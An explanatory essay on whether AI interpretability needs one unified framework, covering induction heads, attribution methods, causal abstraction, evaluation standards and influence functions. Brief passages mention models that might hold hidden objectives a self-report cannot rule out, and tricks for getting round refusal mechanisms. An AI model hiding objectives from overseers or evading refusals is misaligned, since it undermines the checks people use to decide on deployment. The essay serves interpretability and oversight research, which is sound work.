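# Does interpretability need one unified framework or several partial explanations?

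## What is being explained, and what could "unified" mean?

Interpretability is the study of what AI models have learned and why they behave as they do. It is needed because, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, their survey of the field, engineers specify how a model learns but not what it learns.

Researchers can explain a trained model's behaviour by identifying the internal parts that produce it, finding the training examples that gave rise to it, or tracing when it formed during training. Specialists in each approach have their own methods and often use different terms for the same things. People who must decide whether an AI system is fit for use want to know whether these explanations have to be combined into one account before anyone can rely on them. That question can't be answered without specifying what "one account" means, and the phrase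 has at least four possible meanings.

### A network and one of its parts

A neural network is a calculation with many adjustable numbers, called weights. When a user types a prompt into a language model, the software turns the text into numbers and combines them with the weights in a series of steps, called layers. The intermediate results are called activations. They change with the prompt, but the weights stay fixed after training.

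Training usually starts from random weights. The training program takes an example, such as a page of text, compares the network's prediction of each next word with the word that follows, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this for an enormous number of examples. Engineers often save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at different points during training.

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running list of numbers for each token's position. Every layer adds to these lists. Leaving out some rescaling, the list $h$ after layer $\ell$ is

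$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{attention}_\ell + \text{MLP}_\ell$$

The attention term carries information between positions. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) term transforms the list at each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final list into a probability for every possible next token. Because the contributions add up, a researcher can ask how much of a prediction came from each part, which is one reason Barez and colleagues think the transformer is well suited to dissection.

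The attention term is a sum over many attention heads, small units that run in parallel. Each head computes a query vector $q_t$ for the current position $t$ and a key vector $k_s$ for each position $s$ up to and including $t$. It gives position $s$ a weight proportional to $\exp(q_t \cdot k_s / \sqrt{d})$, where $d$ is the number of entries in each vector, so a close match between query and key produces a large weight. The head then copies information from the heavily weighted positions into the list at $t$.

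Researchers understand induction heads unusually well. In a text of the form "A B … A", an induction head raises the probability that B comes next. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a text in which "Michael Jordan" has appeared once and "Michael" now appears again. Completing the name takes two heads in different layers.

1. In an early layer, a previous-token head copies into each position some information about the token just before it. The list at "Jordan" now contains a trace of "Michael".
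2. In a later layer, the induction head computes a query at the second "Michael" that matches any key with a trace of "Michael" in it. The best match is the position of "Jordan". The head copies "Jordan" forward, and its probability goes up.

*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that two layers are necessary because B and the second A share no information at the outset. Without the previous-token head, the query would have nothing to match. Ordinary attention heads acquire this mechanism during standard training. It doesn't depend on the model having learned that "Jordan" tends to follow "Michael", so researchers can test for it with nonsense. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) repeated a random string of tokens and measured how much weight each head, at a token's second appearance, gave to the token that followed the first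 appearance. The average of these weights is the head's induction score.

### Four questions about one prediction

A component explanation identifies the internal parts of a model that produce a behaviour. These parts may be single neurons, attention heads, or features, which are patterns of activation that represent a concept. Researchers call a set of connected parts a circuit when it carries out an identifiable computation. The previous-token head and the induction head together form one. Explaining the prediction "Jordan" this way means finding out which heads raise its probability, what each head computes, and whether the model still predicts "Jordan" without them.

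A data explanation identifies the training examples behind a behaviour. For a model that completes repeated sequences, it would identify which documents led the model to do this, probably repetitive text, and whether a model trained without them would do the same. A training explanation describes how and when the mechanism formed. For the induction head, that means finding out at which checkpoint it first appears, whether it forms gradually or suddenly, and what had to be in place beforehand.

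A fourth target is the input. An explanation of this kind identifies the words of the prompt on which the prediction depends. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) defines attribution as giving each input feature, training example or component a score for its influence on a particular output. A score is not a full explanation. Someone who learns that a head has a high score for "Jordan" knows where to look, but does not yet know how queries, keys and the trace of "Michael" are involved.

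Before asking whether two of these explanations agree, one has to check that they explain the same thing. In *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, Räz (2024) sorts explanations by what they explain and what they use to explain it. "Why did the model predict 'Jordan' here?" concerns a single output, "Why can the model complete repeated sequences at all?" concerns a general ability, and "Why did it acquire an induction head?" concerns an episode in the model's history. Induction heads answer the question about the output, but even a thorough study of them does not answer the question about the history.

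### Four senses of unity, two kinds of plurality

The most modest claim of unity is that different kinds of interpretability research share methods. A researcher can delete a word from the prompt, a document from the training set or a head from the model, and each time measure the change in the probability of "Jordan". Zhang and colleagues argue that input, data and component attribution share such techniques and differ mainly in their targets. But the researcher still ends up with separate lists of scores for words, documents and heads, and no way to tell how the entries in one list relate to those in another. Philosophers faced a similar gap when the Vienna Circle, which campaigned for the unity of science between the world wars, sought one method and one language for every science. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Unity of Science* (2007) points out that a common method did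 not imply any unity of content.

Researchers can also agree on standards for judging explanations. Barez and colleagues propose five for work on model internals:

- importance scores should match the effects of real interventions
- the named parts should account for most of the behaviour
- the finding should survive a change of random seed or of wording
- the parts should be necessary, sufficient and specific to the behaviour
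- people should be able to use the explanation, for example to predict the model or repair it.

The name "unified evaluation framework" is fair, but the framework unifies only how explanations are scored. If it were extended to data explanations, an explanation based on attention heads and one based on training documents could both get top scores and still be unrelated.

Integration goes further by linking explanations of different kinds so that each constrains the others in one account of one behaviour. Suppose a data explanation traces the induction head to a set of repetitive documents. Then a model trained without those documents should complete "Michael Jordan" badly and lack any head with a high induction score. If it does have such a head, something in the joint account is wrong. A data explanation that covered only the model's outputs could not be tested this way. Integration does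 not make one kind of explanation more basic than the rest. Otto Neurath, a member of the Vienna Circle, argued for roughly this type of unity from cases such as forest fires, which can only be predicted and controlled by using several sciences together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his view as "unity of science at the point of action".

In the most demanding sense, "unified" means that all the explanations follow from one basic theory. In 1961, Ernst Nagel set out the classic conditions for reducing one theory to another. Bridge principles must connect the terms of the two theories, and the laws of the reduced theory must follow deductively from those of the basic one. For the induction head, this would take a theory of learning that, given the architecture, data and training procedure, lets somebody derive that the head will form, when it will do so and what it will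 compute. In 2024, Räz saw no consolidated theory of deep learning and concluded that explanations at different levels were not yet firmly integrated.

People who expect no such theory must still decide how partial explanations should relate to each other. Explanatory pluralism is the view that several kinds of explanation are legitimate and need not be reduced to one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Pluralism*, philosophers now argue less about whether to be pluralists than about how. Some pluralists let each explanation stand alone, with its own question and tests, and see no need to reconcile it with the others. Others insist that explanations be connected, at least locally. The philosopher of biology Sandra Mitchell defends this second view in *Why integrative pluralism?*. She argues that a model of a single cause is valuable but partial, and that scientists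 should integrate such models when they explain a concrete case. *Pluralism and complexity without integration?* replies that her demand assumes integration is achievable, which may be false.

In *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI*, Yao (2021) extends pluralism to AI. A developer looking for a bug and a regulator who doubts whether the model should be used at all need different kinds of explanation. Yao holds that neither kind subsumes the other, but allows that they may depend on one another.

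Linked plurality and integration are the same position, so a pluralist like Mitchell and a unifier who wants only integration could run the same research programme. The disagreement with consequences for AI is about whether explanations need to be linked at all or can be adequate on their own.

### Complete and unified are different properties

Unity and completeness are different properties of an explanation, though they are easy to confuse. In an invented example, three heads raise a model's score for "Jordan" (the number that the model later converts into a probability). One induction head adds 3 points, another adds 1.5, and a head that favours common surnames adds 0.5. A researcher who reports all three has a complete component explanation, because she has accounted for all 5 points, but it doesn't cover where the heads came from. A colleague studies only the 3-point head. He finds the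 documents that gave rise to it, identifies the checkpoint at which it appeared, and shows that it doesn't form when he removes those documents from the training data. His explanation is unified in the sense of integration, because it joins component, data and training, but it accounts for only 3 of the 5 points.

In principle, a complete explanation would seem to include the origins and every link between them and the heads, since these are relevant facts too, but nobody could use it. Räz considers citing the entire history behind an output, including the whole model, its data and its training, and concludes that this would not be an explanation because it is too large for anyone to grasp. In practice, researchers measure completeness within one kind of explanation. For Barez and colleagues, it is the share of the behaviour that the identified parts account for, and they report that a circuit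 typically explains 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in a behaviour. A circuit could reach 100 per cent on that measure even if its discoverers knew nothing about the training data.

### Claims of presence and claims of absence

The distinction matters for oversight, which means checking an AI system well enough to decide whether to deploy, restrict, correct or withdraw it. Some of these decisions rest on a claim that the model has a particular fault, and others on a claim that it doesn't. For example, a company might fear that its assistant will repeat passwords from earlier in a conversation, which an induction head could well do. One logged instance is enough to show that the fault is present. A researcher might then correctly identify the head responsible while understanding almost nothing else about the model.

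To establish absence, she would have to consider every head, every kind of prompt, and every other mechanism that could do the same job. Other mechanisms are possible even in this well-studied area. In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a pattern from its prompt without changing its weights. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) presents evidence that induction heads play a major role in it, while *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* compares them with a second candidate, function-vector heads. Finding no induction heads would therefore not show that the model cannot learn from its prompt.

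Barez and colleagues make a similar distinction. They write that behavioural tests can only confirm that a capability is present, and they list verifying its absence among the tasks for which researchers most need to analyse a model's internals. They also warn that a model's own report cannot establish that it has no hidden objective. A claim of absence therefore needs a very complete explanation, but it is much less clear that it needs a unified one.

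### How researchers divide the work

The field's present divisions do not follow the lines between component, data and training. Barez and colleagues sort research by its aims and assumptions, into six orientations:

- In pragmatic interpretability, researchers choose measurable tasks that bear on safety and use whatever method works, with or without a full explanation.
- In ambitious interpretability, they try to reverse-engineer the model completely, because they hold that partial understanding cannot rule out hidden failures.
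- In developmental interpretability, they look for mathematical descriptions of how structures and capabilities emerge during training.
- In interpretability across time, they use knowledge of training to predict undesirable behaviour before the run is over and to prevent it.
- In introspective interpretability, they use the model as its own explainer, often after training it to report faithfully on its workings.
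- In automated interpretability, they hand the discovery, description and checking of internal parts to automated systems, so that the work can keep up with the size of the models.

None of the six orientations is devoted to data explanations. Barez and colleagues do not generally count data attribution as a mechanistic method, because it traces a behaviour to the training data without examining the internal computation. They cover it because researchers increasingly use the two together, analysing a model's internals to suggest where a behaviour came from and then searching the training data to check. Of the six, ambitious interpretability is the one that aims for completeness. Interpretability across time comes closest to integration, because it draws on studies of training data, studies of internal mechanisms across checkpoints, and scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its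 size, data and computing power. Barez and colleagues recommend no single orientation over the others, and they expect researchers to combine them.

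## Do explanations by input, data and component already share a framework?

Different kinds of explanation would be easier to combine if they already had a common form. Zhang and colleagues argue that attributions do. In their view, three research communities have developed much the same methods under different names: explainable AI for input features, data-centric AI for training examples, and mechanistic interpretability for components. Other researchers want something more ambitious, either a general theory of interpretability or one standard for judging every explanation. The proposals unify quite different things, and none yet connects a model's parts to the data that shaped them.

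### One scoring function for three targets

For a trained model $f$ and its output $f(x)$ on one input $x$, an attribution function assigns a score to every item on a list. Zhang and colleagues write $\phi_i(x)$ for the score of input feature $i$, $\psi_j(x)$ for training example $j$ and $\gamma_k(x)$ for component $k$. All three scores concern the same output, and researchers compute them with the same three techniques.

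Perturbation means changing something and measuring the effect on the output. For inputs, Occlusion replaces part of an image with a grey square. For training data, leave-one-out removes one example, trains the model again and compares the two models' outputs. For components, causal tracing, also called activation patching, runs the model on a normal input, then on a corrupted version of it, and then on the corrupted version again with one component's activation restored to its value from the normal run. The more of the original output this restores, the higher the component's score.

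Changing one item at a time has the same weakness in all three cases. If two items are redundant with each other, removing either one has no effect, so both get a score of zero. The Shapley value, from game theory, avoids this by averaging the effect of adding an item to each subset of the others. Researchers have applied it to features, training examples and neurons, but it takes a lot of computation. With $n$ training examples there are $2^n$ subsets, and each requires a separate training run, so in practice people approximate the value.

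A gradient is a rate of change, so researchers can use it to estimate the effect of a change without making it. The vanilla gradients method takes the derivative of the output with respect to each input feature. For training data, TracIn takes two gradients with respect to the weights at each training step, one for a training example and one for the test input, and computes their dot product. A large positive total over all the steps indicates that learning from the example pushed the weights in a direction that also reduced the error on the test input. For components, attribution patching estimates the result of activation patching by multiplying the difference between a component's normal and corrupted activations by the gradient with respect to that activation. This takes only two forward passes and one backward pass to score every component.

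In linear approximation, researchers fit a weighted sum to the model's behaviour and use the weights as scores. LIME switches input features on and off in many combinations, records the outputs and fits the sum to them. Datamodels does this with training examples, which requires retraining the model on many different subsets. COAR does it with model components, and predicts the effect of removing a set of them by adding up their individual scores. The three procedures are nearly the same apart from what the researcher switches off.

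### A model small enough to check by hand

How much this common form delivers is easiest to judge on a model that one can work out on paper. Here is an invented one:

$$f = a x_1 + b x_2$$

Training sets $a$ to the mean of its training values, 2 and 4, so $a = 3$, and sets $b$ to its only training value, 1. For the input $(1, 2)$, the output is $3 \cdot 1 + 1 \cdot 2 = 5$. Removing a feature means setting it to zero, removing a component means deleting its term, and removing a training value means training again without it. A weight with no training values left is set to 0.

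| Item removed | New calculation | New output | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature $x_1$ | $3 \cdot 0 + 1 \cdot 2$ | 2 | −3 |
| Feature $x_2$ | $3 \cdot 1 + 1 \cdot 0$ | 3 | −2 |
| Component $a x_1$ | $1 \cdot 2$ | 2 | −3 |
| Component $b x_2$ | $3 \cdot 1$ | 3 | −2 |
| Training value 2 | $4 \cdot 1 + 1 \cdot 2$ | 6 | +1 |
| Training value 4 | $2 \cdot 1 + 1 \cdot 2$ | 4 | −1 |
| Training value 1 | $3 \cdot 1 + 0 \cdot 2$ | 3 | −2 |

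Every score in the table comes from removing something, but the three kinds of score show different things. Feature scores show what the output depended on in this input, component scores show which part of the calculation produced it, and data scores show what it would have been after a different training run. Feature and component scores match here only because each component uses exactly one feature. If a single component handled both features, removing it would take away all 5 points.

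The data scores do not match the others. The component $a x_1$ contributes 3 points, but the two values that produced it have scores of +1 and −1, which cancel out. Removing both values, 2 and 4, lowers the output by 3 points, but somebody who saw only their scores might think that together they hardly mattered.

No formula could translate the data scores into the component scores, or the reverse. If the training values were 12 and 14 instead of 2 and 4, $a$ would be 13 and its component would contribute 13 points, but the data scores would still be +1, −1 and −2. If both training values were 3, the component scores would stay at 3 and 2, but the data scores for those two values would drop to zero.

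Using the Shapley value instead narrows the gap. The training value 2 raises the output by 2 if it comes first and lowers it by 1 if it comes after the 4, so its score is the average, 0.5. The same calculation gives 2.5 for the 4 and 2 for the 1. These scores add up to 5, and the scores of the two values behind $a$ add up to 3, which is what the component contributes. But making that comparison requires already knowing that the 2 and the 4 feed $a$ and the 1 feeds $b$, which none of the lists shows. This model's definition includes that information, but for a language model, finding it takes most of the effort.

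### What follows from the shared techniques

Zhang and colleagues draw mainly practical conclusions. Methods that share techniques also share difficulties. Perturbing thousands of items is slow, results vary with the random seed, and an attribution may score well on one measure of quality and badly on another. A remedy that works for one kind of attribution is therefore worth trying on the others. The comparison also reveals gaps in past work. Researchers have hardly ever used second derivatives to score components, though they have used them to score features and training examples. Zhang and colleagues also expect benefits for regulation. Someone investigating a biased model could use feature scores to find discriminatory input patterns, data scores to trace problematic training samples, and component scores to find which parts of the model need adjusting.

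They also think no single type of attribution is sufficient. Feature attribution might give no sign that a model relies on sensitive attributes, while component attribution turns up neurons that encode biased patterns. This is an argument for integrating the types. They have shown that the types share methods, but they leave the integration to future research, including the questions of when different attributions contradict each other and how patterns in the training data end up in neurons.

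Some researchers would rather keep the fields apart because each has benefited from developing independently and has its own natural comparisons. Component attribution, for example, is naturally compared with model pruning, and data attribution with methods for selecting training data. Zhang and colleagues accept the point about comparisons but reply that a common view can still suggest new research. They also concede that their three techniques leave out some methods, such as sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to break activations down into simpler features.

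Zhang and colleagues also discuss Saphra and Wiegreffe's 2024 observation that communities attach different meanings to attribution for historical, cultural and methodological reasons, and they regard it as compatible with their own position. The invented model suggests that the observation is harder to reconcile with that position, because communities can share a technique without sharing a finding. To one community, "this matters" means that the output falls by 3 without it. To another, it means that the output would have been 1 higher after a different training run.

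### Eight methods as one approximation

For input features alone, unification has gone further. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, proved that eight popular methods all do the same thing with different settings. Each replaces the model $f$, in the neighbourhood of an input $x_0$, with a simpler function $g^*$:

$$g^* = \underset{g \in \mathcal{G}}{\arg\min}\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \mathcal{Z}}\; \ell(f, g, x_0, \xi)$$

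$\mathcal{G}$ is a class of simple functions, which are linear for all eight methods. The disturbance $\xi$ is a random change to $x_0$, drawn from a distribution $\mathcal{Z}$ that defines the neighbourhood, and the loss $\ell$ measures how much $f$ and $g$ disagree. Choosing $\mathcal{Z}$ and $\ell$ fixes the method. Gaussian noise and a loss that compares gradients give SmoothGrad, which becomes vanilla gradients as the noise shrinks towards zero. Multiplying the whole input by a random factor between 0 and 1 gives Integrated Gradients. LIME and the related KernelSHAP both switch features on and off in combinations, but weight the combinations differently.

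This explains why respectable methods often disagree about the same prediction, which had puzzled users. In the invented model above, vanilla gradients gives the features scores of 3 and 1, while Occlusion gives 3 and 2. Both are right, because the output rises by 1 for each unit of $x_2$, and $x_2$ is 2.

Finding the best method cannot remove the disagreement, because no method is best in every neighbourhood. Let $d(f, \mathcal{G})$ be the largest error that the best simple function makes anywhere in the input space. Han and colleagues proved that if an explanation is accurate in one neighbourhood, its error reaches at least $d(f, \mathcal{G})$ in some other neighbourhood. This bound is zero only when $f$ is itself one of the simple functions. Users therefore have to decide which neighbourhood they care about before they can judge which explanation is best. Han and colleagues also recommend,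 as a sanity check, choosing methods that recover $f$ exactly when $f$ is simple. Six other well-known methods, including Grad-CAM and DeepLIFT, do not fit the scheme.

Because these methods share a form, they also share limits. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) examines what an explanation adds to a user's knowledge of $f$ when she already knows the model's prediction. If she can assume little or nothing about $f$, common methods of this kind add nothing. They become informative once she can assume that $f$ is robust or simple. The paper informally conjectures that a function has useful local explanations at every data point only if it is simple. If so, a user who distrusts LIME on a complicated model will not solve the problem by switching to KernelSHAP.

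Zhang and colleagues suggest that function approximation might also unify the other two kinds of attribution. Data attribution would approximate the model's weights as a function of the training examples, and component attribution would approximate its predictions as a function of the components. This is still a hypothesis. Even if it holds, the three approximations will be over different spaces, and researchers will still have to work out how a point in one space corresponds to a point in another.

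### Causal abstraction

Scores leave out what a component computes. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) starts from the opposite problem, too much detail. Anyone with access to a neural network can read every weight and activation, but nobody can follow a calculation at that level. Researchers therefore propose a simpler algorithm to describe what the network does, and they need a way to tell whether that description is faithful or merely plausible.

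The theory of causal abstraction supplies a test of whether an algorithm describes what a network computes. A researcher proposes an algorithm and assigns each of its variables to some part of the network's activations. The algorithm is a faithful abstraction if changing a variable and changing the matching activations have corresponding effects. Suppose she thinks that a network adds three numbers by first adding $x$ and $y$ and then adding $z$. She runs it on $(4, 5, 6)$ and records the activations she thinks hold $x + y$. Then she runs it on $(1, 2, 3)$ and inserts the recorded activations partway through. If she is right, the output changes from 6 to 12, because the network is now adding 9 and 3. Any other output counts against her algorithm or her choice of activations. Researchers can repeat this swap, called an interchange intervention, over many pairs of inputs and use the proportion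 of correct predictions to measure how well the algorithm approximates the network.

Geiger and colleagues had to extend the theory of causal abstraction to make it suit neural networks. Earlier versions required each high-level variable to have its own set of neurons, but networks often spread several concepts over the same neurons. The extended theory covers activation patching, circuit analysis, sparse autoencoders, steering (changing activations to shift a model's behaviour) and several other methods for studying components. They also connect it to LIME and Integrated Gradients, which explain outputs by input. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) also describes causal abstraction as a way to unify methods that intervene on a network, but adds that with large language models researchers can in practice aim only for an approximate abstraction.

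This framework comes closest to integration among those that researchers apply to existing models. It ties an algorithm to a set of activations, and evidence about either can overturn claims about the other. But both describe one calculation in a trained model. The causal model could perhaps also include the training run, with documents as causes of the weights, though none of the methods that Geiger and colleagues bring together does this.

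### Matching claims to evidence

A well-designed intervention may still fail to support its author's claims about it. In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) propose that researchers sort their claims using computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal ladder. Their main example is a language model's refusal of harmful requests.

1. On the lowest rung are associations. If activations at some layer predict whether the model will refuse, then a researcher can read refusal off that layer. It does not follow that the layer produces the refusal.
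2. Interventions come next. If changing those activations changes how often the model refuses, the researcher has shown an effect on the prompts she tested. She has not shown that this is *the* refusal mechanism, or that it will hold up against new tricks for getting round it.
3. Counterfactuals are at the top. Here the claim concerns one prompt on which the model did comply, and says that a particular change to the activations would have made it refuse.

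Evidence from one rung does not justify a claim on the rung above. Joshi and colleagues checked 186 claims in 50 papers and found that roughly half could be read as stronger than their evidence allowed. In a typical case, researchers run a patching experiment and write that they have found "the" circuit. The estimate of half depends on which rungs the annotators assigned to verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", so it measures how much room the claims leave for misreading. Joshi and colleagues blame the field's unsettled vocabulary more than its findings.

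Joshi and colleagues argue that success on a test task matters only if it carries over to other situations, and that researchers need a reason to expect that it will. This answers a pragmatic researcher who might say that nobody needs a theory of what a method has identified if the method succeeds on a well-chosen test task. They point to classifiers built on sparse autoencoder features, which did well on familiar data but failed when the data changed.

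The ladder provides a common standard of evidence for different kinds of explanation. Joshi and colleagues apply it to the insides of models, but researchers could use it just as well to grade data explanations. Finding training documents that resemble an output is an association, and retraining the model without them is an intervention. Researchers could also grade claims that link data to components. To show that certain documents produced a certain attention head, they would have to intervene on the documents and then examine the head, as in mechanistic data attribution. The ladder can therefore help researchers identify what evidence an integrated explanation needs, but they must still find the explanation.

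### Scoring whole explanations

When two explanations both rest on sound experiments, people need grounds for preferring one to the other. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) gather such grounds from four traditions in the philosophy of science and call them explanatory virtues. These include accuracy, simplicity, falsifiability, appeal to general laws, and being hard to vary, which means that nobody can easily adjust the explanation to fit awkward new data.

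Unification is on the list as well, with a definition of its own. For observations $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and an explanation $E$, the authors first define co-explanation:

$$\text{CoEx}(E) = \log \frac{P(x_1, \dots, x_n \mid E)}{\prod_i P(x_i \mid E)}$$

The numerator is the probability that $E$ gives to all the observations together, and the denominator is the probability they would have if they were unrelated. Suppose that, according to some explanation, a model has a 50 per cent chance of completing a repeated name and the same chance of completing a repeated string of nonsense. Suppose also that one mechanism does both, so the model succeeds at both or neither. The probability of both successes is then 0.5, whereas it would be 0.25 if they were unrelated. The ratio is 2, so the co-explanation is one bit. Unification is the average co-explanation over the data one might observe.

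Ayonrinde and Jaburi find circuit explanations weak by this measure. Researchers usually study one circuit for one task and give little attention to parts that several circuits share. Induction heads are an exception, since there is evidence that models reuse them for many tasks. Ayonrinde and Jaburi want more explanations of that type, and more general laws like those physicists look for.

The word "unification" could mislead here, because Ayonrinde and Jaburi use it to mean explaining many behaviours with the same few parts. An explanation could score very highly on this without including anything about training data. They also treat unification as one virtue among many that make an explanation preferable, not as a requirement. Their framework offers shared standards and some encouragement to look for a basic theory.

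Barez and colleagues consider such philosophical proposals largely conceptual and want something researchers can compute. They see a practical need for it because researchers use sparse autoencoders, circuits and steering vectors (directions added to a model's activations) for the same purpose, to steer a model's outputs, but judge them by different measures. Sparse autoencoders are judged by how well they reconstruct activations, circuits by how much of a behaviour they reproduce, and steering vectors by how far they shift the behaviour.

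Barez and colleagues base their five standards mostly on one quantity, the change in the model's performance when someone replaces the activations of a set of components with reference values. To test attribution faithfulness, a researcher correlates a method's scores with these changes. To test completeness, she can measure the share of prompts on which the change is large enough to matter. To test human interpretability, she instead compares how well people predict the model's behaviour with and without the explanation.

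Causal validity has three parts. If $M$ is the model's average performance on a behaviour, then

$$\text{Necessity} = 1 - \frac{M_{\text{without } S}}{M}, \qquad \text{Sufficiency} = \frac{M_{\text{only } S}}{M}$$

If we treat the invented model's output as its performance, removing the component $a x_1$ leaves 2 of the 5 points, so its necessity is 0.6. Keeping only that component leaves 3 of the 5, so its sufficiency is also 0.6. The remaining part, specificity, is the share of the component's total effect that falls on the target behaviour. For necessity and sufficiency, the paper recommends a comparison with random sets of components of the same size, because almost any damage to a model will change something.

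Barez and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds are partly arbitrary and that scoring all five dimensions takes a lot of resources. Theirs is still the most usable of the proposals for unifying standards, because a researcher could start applying it now. However, it covers very little about how the mechanisms inside a model originate. Training matters mainly for the stability score, which is higher when a finding holds across checkpoints, whereas a researcher studying how an induction head formed would look for a checkpoint where it did not yet exist.

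### Theories built on symmetry

Standards for explanations leave open what makes a model interpretable in the first place. Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, offer a definition. A symmetry, in mathematics and physics, is a property that stays the same under some transformation. A circle looks the same after any rotation. The authors propose four symmetries for an interpretable model:

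- A user can predict its outputs. She gets the same answer by translating the input into her own terms and reasoning about it as she does by running the model and translating the output.
- It keeps only the information that matters for the task.
- Its concepts mean the same as hers.
- It computes in a form that she can reason about, such as a linear rule.

Predicting the outputs is essential but not enough, because a user might predict them without understanding how the model works inside. No one could check this ability directly on every input either, since even a black-and-white image of 10 by 10 pixels has $2^{100}$ (about $10^{30}$) possible versions. The other symmetries make the check manageable by reducing the input to a small number of meaningful concepts, and they let the user follow how the model combines them.

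Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026), in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, turn a similar idea into a procedure for building models. They start with premises about what a particular user can understand and derive symmetries from them. Each symmetry gives a constraint, which they can either build into the architecture or reward the model for meeting during training.

They also use the constraints to test existing models. One constraint is that a model's output should depend only on the concepts it presents to the user. They asked the language model Qwen2.5 for predictions and written reasoning, then measured how much the predictions depended on information missing from that reasoning. On a scale from 0 (the constraint holds) to 1 (the greatest possible violation), the scores were consistently above 0.8.

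Then they trained small language models from scratch on simple stories. When every prediction had to pass through 623 labelled concepts, the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, was more than ten times that of an ordinary model. Adding a second pathway that bypassed the concepts closed most of the gap. Their best design kept this pathway from interfering with the concepts, and changing a concept then affected the next word about twice as much as it did with an unrestricted bypass. They conclude that the supposed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is an artefact of design. That is a fair reading for models with a vocabulary of 2,000 tokens, but the experiment doesn't show whether the design would work at the size of current commercial systems.

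Of all these proposals, the Standard Interpretable Model has most in common with Nagel's demand that everything follow from one basic theory. Its premises imply how to design a model that a given user can understand, but they don't explain why an existing model acquired an induction head. In the paper's comparison of methods, induction heads and causal abstraction satisfy none of the three symmetries, because researchers use them to describe part of a finished model's computation without constraining it. The theory therefore sets aside much of what other researchers hoped to unify. Someone overseeing an ordinary transformer can use it to find out in what respects the model is not interpretable, but will need other methods to explain what the model does.

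Joshi and colleagues have two further doubts about defining interpretability through symmetries. It is not yet clear which practical failures to expect when a method violates a symmetry. And if researchers favour symmetries that suit humans, they may overlook structure that affects the model's behaviour but matches no human concept, which would be a serious drawback for anyone looking for hidden faults.

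### Does interpretability depend on the user?

One objection to any general theory of this kind is that what counts as interpretable depends on who is asking and why, so there may be no universal definition. Barbiero and colleagues attribute this view to Murphy and give an example that seems at first to support it. A model responds when exactly one of its two inputs is on. A student who can reason only with weighted sums cannot follow it, because no weighted sum behaves that way. A researcher who also knows functions with a bend in them can follow it, so the model is interpretable to the researcher but not to the student.

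Barbiero and colleagues reply that mathematics can handle this by treating the user as a variable, and three of their four symmetries already refer to a user. They separate the choice of premises, which depends on the user, the task and the field, from the question of whether a model satisfies them. Once the premises are fixed, that question is a formal one, which researchers can settle by proof or measurement without asking users. They compare this to geometry, where changing Euclid's postulates produces a different but equally consistent system.

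The reply works as a defence of general definitions, but it offers much less to anyone who hoped for a single account, since the template produces a separate theory for each user. Yao's developer is looking for a bug, while his regulator doubts whether the model should be in use. They would start from different premises and might reach different verdicts. Both verdicts could be correct, and the template contains no rule for relating them.

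Another way to limit the objection is to ask what depends on the user. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it leads to the same outputs as the model. It is explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the model's activations, layer by layer. Two programs can sort a list by different procedures and always return the same result, so an explanation that describes the wrong procedure can be behaviourally faithful but not explanatorily faithful. The procedure a program uses does not depend on who is asking. The same should hold for a network, although researchers disagree about whether its steps always have just one correct description.

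On this view, users choose which explanations are worth having from among those that are true of the model. Dependence on the task is a harder problem. Barez and colleagues warn that a method may do well on factual recall and badly on reasoning, so its scores on one task are weak evidence about another. An overseer who needs to know about both will have to test the method on both.

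## What does knowing how a model was trained add?

*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Chen, Luo and Pan, 2026) traces attention heads to the training data behind them, a link the frameworks above lack, and tests the result by retraining the models. It is the strongest evidence so far that researchers can join component, data and training explanations. An overseer may not need the joined explanation, however, because a model's weights already determine what it does.

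### How an influence function works

Leave-one-out retraining is impractical with millions of training examples, so researchers estimate its result with an influence function, a tool from statistics which approximates how the trained weights would shift if one example counted slightly more.

Training looks for weights $\theta$ that minimise the loss $\mathcal{L}$, a measure of the model's error, averaged over all the examples. At the minimum, the average loss has no slope. Letting an example $z$ count for more, by a small amount $\epsilon$, adds a slope of $\epsilon \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(z)$. The gradient $\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(z)$ lists how fast the loss on $z$ changes with each weight. The weights now have to move until the slopes cancel. How far they move depends on how sharply the average loss curves, which is what the Hessian $H$, its matrix of second derivatives, describes.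 For small $\epsilon$ the shift is

$$\Delta\theta \approx -\epsilon\, H^{-1} \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(z)$$

To get from the weights to behaviour, researchers take the dot product of this shift with the gradient of the loss on a test example $z_{\text{test}}$. Per unit of $\epsilon$, the influence of $z$ is

$$\mathcal{I}(z, z_{\text{test}}) = -\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(z_{\text{test}})^\top H^{-1} \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(z)$$

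A negative score means that counting $z$ for more would reduce the error on $z_{\text{test}}$.

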